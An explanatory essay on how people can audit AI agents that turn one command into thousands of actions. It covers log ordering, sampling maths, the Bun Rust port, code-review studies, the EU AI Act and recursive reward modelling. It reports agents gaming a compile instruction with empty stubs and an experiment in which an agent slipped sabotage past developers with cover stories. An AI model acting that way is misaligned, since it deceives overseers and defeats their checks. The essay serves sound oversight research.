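# Can a human audit one command carried out by many automated systems?

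## What it means to check a command that many systems carry out

Human oversight of automated systems means that a person checks what machines and programs do, and stops or corrects them where necessary. The task changes when one instruction sets off more actions than its author could read. Electricity grids, data centres and stock exchanges have worked that way for decades. AI agents, which are language models that can take actions through software tools, now bring the same situation to programming and office work. The person who gave the instruction is still responsible for the result, and needs a way to check that it is what they intended.

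Suppose the head of operations at a retailer with two million customers gives an AI agent one instruction, "move our customer records to the new database." The agent drafts a six-step plan: set up the new tables, write rules that match old fields to new ones, and then, for one region at a time, copy the records, compare the copy with the original, switch the shop's software over and delete the original. It hands these steps to five other agents. Each of them plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats this loop as the distinguishing feature of an agent. By the next morning, the agents have taken 10,000 actions, including queries, batch writes, file transfers, deletions and messages to one another.

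The instruction is a *command* because it states a goal and leaves the list of actions open. A *subsystem* is any agent, program or machine that carries out part of a command, which includes the five agents and the database's import tool. *Fan-out* is the spread of one command into many automated actions, measured by the number of actions, here 10,000. The head of operations is the *overseer*, the human responsible for checking that the agents carried out the command as she meant it. She mainly uses the *execution record*, the stored trace of which subsystem did what, when, and on whose instruction. An *audit* is any check of the plan, the actions or the effects against what she meant.

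She meant more than she typed. She didn't write that customers' addresses must stay private during the move, because it seemed obvious to her.

### Plan, actions and effects

The plan is six lines long, and she can read it in a minute. The actions fill 10,000 entries in the record. The effects are the state of the world afterwards, such as how many customers the new database holds, whether their details match, and whether the shop still takes orders. Any of the three can look fine while another is badly wrong.

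Suppose the plan is sound and she approves it. Hours later an agent reaches action 6,214, which should delete the old records where the region is "north", but the agent enters "all" instead. The database accepts this because "all" is a valid entry in that field, and it also deletes the old records of regions that nobody has copied yet. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of the research on agents, lists among the limits of structured software calls that an argument can be valid in form but wrong in meaning. Her approval could not have caught the error because the plan did not include the argument, which the agent chose long after she approved the plan.

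Suppose instead that every customer's record arrives intact. To speed up the copying, one agent exported the records to a file in cloud storage and made it readable to anyone with the link. A second agent fetched the file, loaded it and deleted it. The customers' addresses were exposed for forty minutes. The next morning both databases match, and no trace of the file remains outside the execution record. Each call was within the agents' permissions. Zhu and Cai also warn that a series of individually permitted calls can add up to an outcome that no one would have permitted. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how researchers trace agents' work, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a correct final answer doesn't show whether the tool calls behind it were justified.

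Checking effects is still better than taking the agents' word, because an agent can mark a task as completed when the world is not in the state the overseer wanted. Zhu and Cai point to τ-bench, a test in which agents handle retail and airline requests and the scoring program inspects the final state of the database. They rank that kind of evidence above a persuasive transcript. But a database comparison covers only what someone thought to compare, so it would miss an open file elsewhere.

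### Before, during and after

Audits also differ in when they happen. Before the agents start, the overseer can read the plan, test it on a copy of a thousand customers' data, and set limits. While they run, she can approve or block single actions. Afterwards, she can compare the databases and read the record of what the agents did.

Fan-out harms oversight most in the middle period, while the systems are carrying out the command. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Reviewing each item would leave her making every decision herself again, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, she sees harm only after it has built up. Baum and colleagues draw on Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which divides a supervisor's work into planning, teaching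 the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning. They conclude that monitoring suffers most as automation grows, so supervisors have to rely more on planning and teaching beforehand and on learning afterward. In practice, the overseer writes rules in advance and sets the conditions for an *escalation*, a subsystem's request for a human decision before it continues.

A rule such as "ask me before deleting more than one region" would have stopped action 6,214. But she would have had to think of it first, and Baum and colleagues list failures of specification as one way their scheme can break. Their argument is philosophical, so it doesn't measure how often people think of the right rule.

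Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. They define *control* as operational measures, taken beforehand or in real time, that aim to prevent failures. *Oversight* happens after the fact or through policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. A database lock that refuses any deletion without a backup is control, while the comparison the next morning is oversight. A trial run on copied data is also oversight, even though it comes first, and it prevents nothing until somebody changes the plan in response. Manheim and Homewood therefore claim that oversight can prevent harm only where it can trigger some control. An alarm about mass deletions is of little use to an overseer who cannot halt them, or who needs five minutes to understand an operation that takes one second.

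Whether a human check counts as oversight or control depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood describe a factory line with a human inspector at its end, which a manager could document either as an automated process under oversight or as a single process that includes a human control. They argue that all oversight depends on the ability to detect failures, and that a human in the loop who lacks the time or knowledge to detect them is a formality. In an example close to the database case, they say programmers can test a language model's changes to a complex codebase but cannot meaningfully monitor them in real time, because often even the system's developers do not understand the effects.

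### Why the record is not one list

An overseer who checks the execution record afterward will probably open a log sorted by time. When several agents are working, that order can mislead her.

At 02:14:07 the comparing agent finds 300 customers missing from the northern copy and sends a warning. At 02:14:08 the deleting agent removes the northern originals, and at 02:14:09 the warning reaches it. Because the sorted log lists the warning before the deletion, a reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that the deleting agent ignored the warning. The fault lies in the workflow, which let deletion go ahead without the result of the comparison, so replacing the deleting agent would not fix the problem.

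*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes the same situation in code review. One agent tests a patch, and another decides whether to merge it. When the merging agent decides, it has received a pass, but a later failure is still in transit. A monitor that sorted events by sending time would wrongly treat the failure as already received. Bollig defines the correct order by cause. One event precedes another if the same agent did the first before the second, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from the first to the second. Mathematicians call this a partial order because some pairs of events, such as the sending of the warning and the deletion, have no order.

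The number of lists consistent with this structure grows quickly. If two agents each take three actions without exchanging a message, their six events can be listed in 20 orders without contradicting anything that happened. A log records only one of those orders. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging groups of agents, keeps the observed order for replay but treats it as only one possible arrangement of the underlying graph. Bollig's software recovers the causal order by having each agent keep a vector clock, which is a tally of how many of every other agent's events could have influenced it, and attach the tally to its messages. If the deleting agent's tally for the comparing agent was 41 at the time of the deletion, and the warning was the comparing agent's event 42, the overseer can see that the warning played no part in the deletion.

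An auditor has to follow causal links across agents to assign blame for a failure, as well as to reconstruct the sequence of events. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) observes that agents' failures often have no single faulty step, because locally reasonable decisions compound into a bad outcome.

An audit also depends on who writes the record. *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (2026) describes a model in which each subagent builds its own trace and passes it up when finished, and the parent agent attaches it at the point where it made the call. This needs no central recorder, which is convenient at large scale, but it means that the overseer's evidence about a sub-task comes from the subsystem that performed it. Protecting the record against later tampering would help, but Wang and colleagues found little reporting of such protection in the 71 works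 they reviewed, a curated selection that does not cover the whole field.

### What reading a sample can find

An auditor still has to read even a perfect record. If the systems take 10,000 actions in one night and the auditor spends 30 seconds on each, checking them all takes about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks.

The agents are unlikely to get through the night without an error. If each action independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 10,000 are right is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. For a 95% chance of no errors, the error rate could be no higher than about one in 195,000 actions. Real errors are not independent. Reid and colleagues note that early errors on long tasks compound over every later step, so some faults come in large clusters while others are isolated.

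An overseer can read a random sample of the actions instead of all of them. If a fraction *p* of the actions are bad, the probability that *n* randomly chosen actions are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad action, she needs that probability to be at most 5%. This requires a sample of roughly 3/*p* actions, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

| Bad actions among 10,000 | Sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Reading time |
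|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 60 | 30 minutes |
| 100 (1%) | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 10 (0.1%) | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 (0.01%) | 9,500 | 79 hours |

The shortcut slightly overestimates the sample size needed when the sample is a large part of the whole. With 10 bad actions in 10,000, reading about 2,600 is enough. The shortcut fails for a single bad action, where it gives a sample size of 30,000, three times the number of actions that exist. A sample of *n* actions contains the one bad action with probability *n*/10,000, so 95% confidence of finding it requires reading 95% of the actions.

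These figures are optimistic because they assume that the overseer recognises every bad action she sees and that finding one is enough, but a sample of 3,000 includes on average only three bad actions out of ten. Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough score for supervision, calculated by multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. An overseer who reads 30% of the actions, spots 80% of the bad ones she reads and can undo half of those has put right 12% of the damage. Manheim and Homewood add that a second reviewer can make up for a lapse of attention but not for a lack of understanding.

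Random sampling is good at measuring common faults. A matching rule that puts surnames in the first-name field will spoil thousands of writes, and a reviewer will find it within an hour of reading. But the deletion with the wrong region and the step that opened the file to strangers were single actions, and a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including either one. To find faults like these, the overseer needs help deciding where to look. Two methods try to provide that help. They are recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help a person evaluate another system's work, and debate, in which two systems argue in front of a judge.

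### Spending a fixed amount of review

A more modest approach is to put limited review time where it is most useful. In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) starts from σ, the agent's success rate on each kind of task before anyone corrects it. He assumes that oversight becomes steadily more demanding as it concentrates in one place, and derives how much of each kind of work to delegate under review. The amount is proportional to σ√(σ(1 − σ)), up to a ceiling that depends on how far the agent has earned trust. This expression peaks at σ = 0.75. Review is most useful at intermediate success rates because reviewers would mostly redo the work of an agent that usually fails, and would rarely find errors in the work of one that nearly always succeeds.

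Azevedo also gives a test of whether review can work at all. If the required quality is *q*, the agent's success rate is σ and the reviewer catches a share *c* of errors, then the fraction of outputs that needs review is at least (*q* − σ)/((1 − σ)*c*). In his example, the agent succeeds 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of errors and the target is 80%, so at least 85% of outputs need review. For the database move, that would take about 71 hours of reading. If the agent succeeded 75% of the time, the requirement would drop to 31%. With the original agent and a 90% target, the formula gives more than 100%, so this reviewer could not reach the target even by reviewing every output. In that case, Azevedo advises against delegating the task as it stands.

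Azevedo's most useful warning is about what he calls masking. Suppose an agent succeeds 67% of the time and a reviewer corrects 70% of its errors. The delivered work is then 90% correct. An overseer who sees only that figure may decide that the agent has earned more freedom and cut back the review, which would lower the quality of the delivered work toward 67%. Azevedo therefore wants organisations to log outcomes both before and after correction wherever one system hands work to another. He also recommends that they estimate both rates over recent periods, check that the quality target is feasible before granting more autonomy, and assign scarce reviewers where they would most improve the whole system.

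That point is often upstream, because when one subsystem's output feeds many others, a single correction protects them all. In the database move, the rules that match old fields to new ones affect every batch of copied records, so checking those rules for ten minutes is more useful than checking any twenty batches for the same time.

The evidence for the scheme is thin. Azevedo, an independent researcher, tested it on simulations built from the same assumptions as the theory and on one partly reconstructed software workflow. He did not compare it with strong alternatives, and his simulated agents never adapt to the reviewer. The model also treats every outcome as simply right or wrong, which is a bigger problem for an overseer worried about action 6,214. Deleting a region's customer records counts the same as misspelling a street name. A kind of action that succeeds 99.9% of the time, as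 deletions might, gets about a tenth of the weight of one that succeeds 75% of the time.

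## How people oversee AI agents on large jobs

Programmers already give AI agents jobs that produce more code than anyone could read, so much of the evidence on how people check such work comes from software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of these jobs in detail. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, and in May 2026 he had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days. Sumner discloses that he has an interest in the outcome, since he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and whose Claude models did the work.

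He wanted to eliminate memory errors in which Bun used memory it had already released, released the same memory twice or never released it. Zig leaves most of the work of releasing memory to the programmer. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program a machine can run, catches many of these errors and adds much of the cleanup code itself.

### How one engineer divided the work

The command was roughly "rewrite Bun in Rust". It didn't specify that the new Bun had to keep the old one's features, speed and architecture, or that the team had to be able to maintain it afterwards. Sumner therefore chose a literal, file-by-file translation that would look like the old code, so that a reviewer could compare the two versions side by side. The team could make it more natural Rust later.

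Sumner began by talking to Claude for about three hours about how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, Gergely describes the guide as a 600-line file that only makes sense to a Rust expert. A second document set out how long the program needs the memory behind every field of every data structure. Two reviewing agents challenged each entry, and Sumner read over the documents himself. He then tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

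The agents worked in about 50 *workflows*, which are scripted loops that hand out tasks and collect the results. One workflow translated files, and another worked through failing tests. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each. In a typical loop, one agent wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the change but not the writer's reasoning.

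One of the bugs the reviewers caught involved memory that Bun had handed to a library to close a moment later. Rust would have released the memory before the library had finished with it, and the library would then have released it again. The faulty code compiled and looked plausible. But the reviewers ran on the same model as the writer, so they may have been prone to miss some of the same kinds of errors.

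Over the 11 days the agents made 6,502 commits, or saved sets of changes. In the busiest hour they made 695, about one every five seconds. The final change added just over a million lines. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers who run several agents at once, cites an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute. At that speed, reading the million lines once would take 420 to 840 hours, more than the 264 hours in 11 days.

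For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the workflows' output and looked for signs of trouble. When he reviewed the final change, he checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the Zig and the Rust and enforcing the two guides. He also compared a lot of the code side by side, though he doesn't say how much. When he found a fault, he usually changed the workflow that had produced it and let the agents redo the work.

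He had to do this about two minutes into the full run because agents sharing one copy of the codebase had begun to run commands that set aside or discarded each other's unsaved changes. He forbade those commands and later spread the agents over four copies.

Another problem came from the wording of an instruction. Sumner asked the agents to get all the code to compile, and they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. This satisfied the literal instruction and would have passed an audit that checked only whether the code compiled. The agents had also started writing suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that the problem stopped within a few hours. The new instruction applied to every later change, which is the advantage Azevedo describes of correcting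 upstream.

### Why a test suite makes a port easier to audit

Bun already had a test suite before the port. On Linux it runs 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million assertions, each checking that an operation gives a particular result. When the agents first ran the suite on the project's build servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later only 23 failed, and on 14 May the suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner then confirmed by hand that the tests were really running. He reports that no test was missing from the final run, which was worth checking because an agent told to make the tests pass could do so by deleting them.

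A port suits this kind of audit because "port this codebase" mostly means that the new program must do what the old one did, so anyone who doubts a result can run both programs and compare. The tests existed before the command, so they couldn't contain the translating agents' misunderstandings. The Bun team had written them in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they test Bun from the outside. If they had been in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and a mistake in a test could have hidden a mistake in the program.

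Few commands come with anything like this. If someone asks agents for a new feature, there is no old program to compare it with, and somebody has to write the tests from the same description the agents used. If one agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misreading of the request into each, and every test will pass. The head of operations with two million customer records can compare the old database with the new one, but she has no test for whether an agent has left a file open to strangers.

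Gergely similarly thinks that repeating the port would take a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

### Which faults surfaced later

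Sumner counts 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that worked before the port, and the team has fixed them all. One came from a line of code that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. The Zig version called a function inside a self-check, and Zig runs that call every time. Rust's nearest equivalent is left out of the version that users download, along with the function call inside it. The call added a file to a list that Bun uses to refresh web pages during development, so refreshing broke in some projects, though it still worked in the debug version.

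In another case, the Rust code set a block size to 64 instead of the original 2,048. A comment next to the number marked it as a stand-in until a later phase of the work. The smaller size cut the number of long file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. A search of the code for "stand-in" would have found the comment in seconds, but apparently nobody acted on it before the merge.

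The smaller limit also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig version. This supports an objection from Andrew Kelley (2026), the lead developer of Zig. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, he asks why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of new code. He calls those lines unreviewed, which leaves out the reviewing agents and Sumner's own reading, although Sumner doesn't claim that any person read everything.

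I think Kelley is right about the tests.

A passing suite shows that the new Bun behaves like the old one in the cases it tests, but gives no information about anything else, including old bugs. The case for the port also rests partly on Rust's compiler, which rules out many memory errors without any test. But about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes some of its rules. In the port's favor, Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the first Rust version fixes.

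The team kept auditing after the merge, completing 11 rounds of security review with an AI tool and setting up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program endless unusual inputs to make it fail. The fuzzer ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

*Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first full release of the Rust version on 20 August 2026. The notes for the next version, 1.4.1, label at least 14 of the bugs it fixed as regressions in 1.4.0. One could cut off the end of a download, and another made some web requests stop too early. Bun's developers don't attribute these bugs to the port. Version 1.4.0 also changed how Bun allocates memory and handles streams of data, so some of the bugs may come from those changes. An overseer who audits effects will often have trouble tracing a fault to the command that caused it, because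 other commands have changed the same system by the time the fault appears.

### Who reviews the code when there is more of it

One expert watched the Bun port closely for 11 days. In everyday work, programmers submit each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reads before it enters the codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to that routine at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

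He and colleagues compare each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Because developers started at different times, this helps separate the effect of the tools from other changes at the company. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and it kept rising with further use. The company came close to its target in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests had its label for AI-written work.

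Although each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, human review coverage fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review coverage overtook it within months of the announcement. A growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. For these approvals, the execution record is the same whether the reviewer read the change carefully and had no objection or barely looked at it.

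The rates at which developers reversed changes and fixed them after merging both stayed flat. This is the study's best evidence that lighter human review did little harm. But both rates count only faults that somebody noticed, and an error such as the briefly exposed customer file might go unnoticed. The size of the effect on output is also uncertain, because developers chose for themselves when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. The company placed no limits on AI use, and He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

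*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures how often a person other than the author formally reviewed pull requests in public, open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. The rate stayed at roughly 80% for pull requests without traces of AI and was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people account for it.

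The same paper reports that the review rate fell below 30% for contributors it calls fleet operators. Their rate was already lower than other contributors' in early 2024, at about 50%, before agentic tools were in use. The arrival of agents can therefore explain only the further drop.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, reports that most pull requests written by a person together with AI were closed without explicit review. People with little ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, while the pattern was reversed for changes that people wrote alone. The lighter scrutiny seems misplaced, because someone who barely knows a codebase is less likely to spot an agent's mistake before submitting it.

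In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. These responses are impressions rather than counts, but they are consistent with the doubling He and colleagues measured.

Many reviewers now also use AI to review code. Among the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% had it generate comments that they checked, and between 13% and 23% let it comment on its own. Only 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. That last use is closest to what an overseer needs when she has 10,000 actions to check and a random sample will probably miss the single bad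 one.

The results in *Level Up!* do not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of having too much to read, but they don't show that it is useless either. The data are correlations, and the interviews suggest that people turn to AI review because they are already overloaded, so reviewers might be worse off without it.

### What developers do while agents work

Pull requests show only the end of the process. To learn about the rest, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents at work. They found that developers oversee an agent in four ways. Developers set rules before giving it a task, plan the task with it, watch it work and review the result. Sumner did all four during the port, including much of the first two in the hours he spent on the guide.

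Earlier research mostly described oversight as reacting to an agent or evaluating its output. The interviews show that developers also work to prevent problems, which fits Baum and colleagues' argument that supervisors of fast systems have to rely more on planning. But the sample is narrow. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. All 17 used agents regularly, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect people with less experience to find oversight harder.

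The developers found agent-written code difficult to review, and one way they coped was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient oversight and accept that it will be imperfect. The risk of this shortcut depends on the tests. Bun's 1.39 million assertions caught many problems but missed 19 regressions. Most projects have far fewer tests, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on patches that pass their tests but don't work.

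Agents are harder to watch when a developer runs several at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people who do this regularly, all from their own research organisation at Microsoft. The interviewees most often ran three sessions at a time, and they often started a second or third to avoid sitting idle while the first ran. They then lost track of which session was working on what, and missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer. When an agent asked for a decision and nobody saw the request, escalation failed on the human side.

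People could not realistically read everything their agents wrote. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that a single user task leads to roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words of output from Claude, which takes about 13 minutes to read at an average speed of 238 words a minute. A developer who gives each of three agents a new task every ten minutes would have about 40 minutes of reading for every ten minutes of work.

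Long and colleagues built a tool, ParallelPilot, to reduce this burden. It helps a developer plan tasks and see which depend on which, keeps a log for each agent, and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. Sixteen developers tried matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tickets at a 63% higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at peak. This is a modest sign of higher operator capacity, the number of machines one person can attend to without their performance falling. Fourteen of the developers preferred the tool to their usual setup.

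However, the developers did not feel significantly more in control or significantly more successful at redirecting an agent. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a small improvement. But the result makes sense, because a dashboard can show that an agent has finished, but developers still have to look at the code to judge whether it did the right thing. Long and colleagues recommend that future tools let developers move quickly from the summary to the evidence behind it.

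Even a warning may not make people look more closely. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted sabotage into their code, and 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. Minimal review accounted for 67% of the failures, and the agent's plausible cover stories for another 22%. So a person's recorded approval of an agent's request is weak evidence that they understood it.

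### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers and logs

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Translating a codebase would not normally fall into that class. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. She must also be able to override its output or stop the system.

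These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A stop button is the easiest of these requirements to meet, at least where stopping causes no damage. Understanding and monitoring are much harder. Developers in the sabotage experiment could reject the code, but many of those who saw a warning accepted the code anyway. Participants who used ParallelPilot could follow more agents but did not feel better able to correct them. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticise governance frameworks, including the Act, for assuming that oversight is feasible without closely examining what it looks like in practice.

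Article 14 is also mainly a design requirement. A provider can give an overseer every tool she needs, and she may still approve changes without reading them, as reviewers at the company that He and colleagues describe may have done. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not limit how many actions one person may be asked to oversee.

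Article 12 covers the execution record. It requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that their operation can be traced. The logs must include events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. This would help the head of operations, who could not have learned about the exposed file any other way. But Article 12 doesn't specify how to combine several agents' logs into one record or preserve the causal order of their actions, so an organisation could keep a complete log for each agent and still be unable to tell whether a warning arrived before a deletion.

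A complete record may also be too long for people to read. The investigators of a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 agents needed AI to read the records.

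## Recursive reward modelling and AI help for the human evaluator

*Scalable oversight* means methods that let a human supervise AI work too large or too difficult to check unaided. One of the main proposals is to give the human AI assistants. Leike, Krueger and colleagues developed one version, recursive reward modelling, at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and described it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They offered it as a research direction and warned that it might not succeed.

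### Learning what the overseer wants

An agent that learns by trial and error needs a score to aim for. Computer games have one, but a task such as "move our customer records to the new database" does not. Someone could score the agent by the number of records it copies per hour, but an agent that maximised that score would have no reason to keep addresses private.

Reward modelling replaces the formula with a learned judgement. A person looks at the results of an agent's attempts at a task and gives feedback, for example by picking the better of two. A separate program, the *reward model*, learns to predict that feedback. It then scores the agent's further attempts, and the agent changes its behaviour to earn higher scores, which is called reinforcement learning. The person keeps giving feedback as the agent improves, but she doesn't have to look at every attempt or know how to do the task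 herself.

The proposal assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, evaluating the outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. In support of the first assumption, Leike and colleagues point out that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning has worked well on other concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs.

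The first assumption looks reasonable for the privacy rule that the head of operations never typed. If she marks down every attempt that exposes an address, the reward model can learn the rule. But it learns only from what she notices. The move that exposed a file for forty minutes ended with two matching databases, so she would probably have given it a high rating, and the model would have learned that exposing files is fine. Learning her intentions therefore depends on how well she can evaluate the work.

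### Where checking is easier than doing

The database move supports the second assumption in one respect. The agents need a night to copy two million records, but a short program can compare the finished copy with the original and list the differences.

The exposed file is a harder case. An agent avoids exposing a file by leaving one setting alone, which takes no effort, but the overseer would have to go through all 10,000 actions to confirm that no agent exposed anything. So evaluation can be harder than the task when the task requires that nothing bad happen along the way. Leike and colleagues name a different exception, yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as finding the answer. They add that asking for an explanation usually solves this, because an explanation is easier to check than to produce.

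The overseer can get similar help with the file. A *helper*, an AI system that assists the human in evaluating another system's work, can tell her that a particular entry in the record made a file readable to everyone with the link. She can confirm this in half a minute, whereas ruling out all flaws is slow. Her confirmation is a *leaf check*, the judgement of one claim small enough for her to verify directly.

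If the helper reports nothing, though, she has learned only that the helper found nothing.

### Helpers that people train in the same way

The method is recursive because the user must train the helper too. The user first trains a simple agent with reward modelling, judging its work unaided. That agent then helps her judge the work of a more capable agent, which can later help her judge a third. This works only if each helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps to judge.

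Leike and colleagues imagine training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading and assessing whole novels would take the user far too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs, though few could write the novel.

The method splits up only the evaluation. The agent still writes the whole novel, using any approach, and the helpers divide up the work of judging its quality. In *Scalable agent alignment*, the slides for a talk, Leike (2019) uses a research paper as an example. The evaluator asks whether the paper is well written, whether it is original, and whether its experiments and proofs are correct, then combines the answers into a verdict.

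The overseer of the database move can divide her evaluation by what needs checking rather than by which of the five agents did the work. She could have one helper compare records, another search every agent's actions for exposed data, and a third check that a backup existed before each deletion. The list of checks has to be complete, because an agent in training may do anything with an aspect of the task that nobody evaluates. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list while another looks for omissions.

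With each round of training, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation herself. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which the chief executive instructs the managers and the managers assess their own staff. The comparison also shows the risk, since a chief executive can be badly misinformed even when every manager in the chain honestly reports what they see.

### A plan, its worst weakness and a verdict

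Without a helper, an agent proposes a plan *x*, and the human decides whether to accept it, where φ(*x*) means that she does. The agent succeeds if there is some plan that she accepts, written ∃*x* φ(*x*), where ∃ means "there is".

A helper now names the plan's worst weakness, *y*. Instead of evaluating the whole plan, the human judges only whether *y* is a real weakness and how serious it is, and φ(*x*, *y*) now means that plan *x* survives objection *y*. The agent wins if the plan survives; otherwise the helper wins. A good plan survives every objection, and Leike and colleagues write the claim that such a plan exists as ∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*), where ∀ means "for every".

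For the database move, *x* is the six-step plan. The helper's objection is that the last step can delete the old records before the comparison has finished. The head of operations checks the condition for starting that step, sees that it doesn't include the comparison, and rejects the plan.

If the human can't judge the objection either, a second helper could answer it with *z*, for instance by pointing to a database rule that blocks every deletion until the comparison has passed. She reads the rule and decides. The formula becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* φ(*x*, *y*, *z*), and each further level adds another quantifier, alternating between "there is" and "for every". This is close to debate, the other main proposal.

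Leike and colleagues compare this alternation with ideas from the theory of computation. Finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can take a computer exponentially long, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Most computer scientists believe that many problems of this kind are harder to solve than to check, and Leike and colleagues take that as support for their second assumption. They also note that practically every formal statement mathematicians care about needs only a finite number of alternating quantifiers, which suggests to them that recursive reward modelling could cover a very wide range of tasks.

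The analogy is imperfect because "for every *y*" covers all possible objections, while a real helper offers the worst one it has found. If the helper overlooks the missing link between the comparison and the deletion, the plan passes.

### Early experiments with books and code

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports the first large test of the idea, done at OpenAI. A program cut each novel into passages, and a version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each passage. The program then joined the summaries in groups of about ten, and the model summarised each group. These steps were repeated until one summary covered the whole book. At every level, people wrote example summaries and chose the better of two attempts by the model, and a reward model learned from their choices.

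Raters above the lowest level read only the summaries from the level below, not the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that having raters read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement. Although the method split up the model's task as well as the evaluation, they count it as a form of recursive reward modelling because the lower summaries helped people judge the higher ones.

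To test the results, the researchers took 40 popular books from 2020 and had two people read each one, write a summary, and rate the other summaries, including the models', from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, they were clearly worse than the human ones. The model's summaries of whole books also scored lower than its work on any of the separate steps, because errors from each level had added up.

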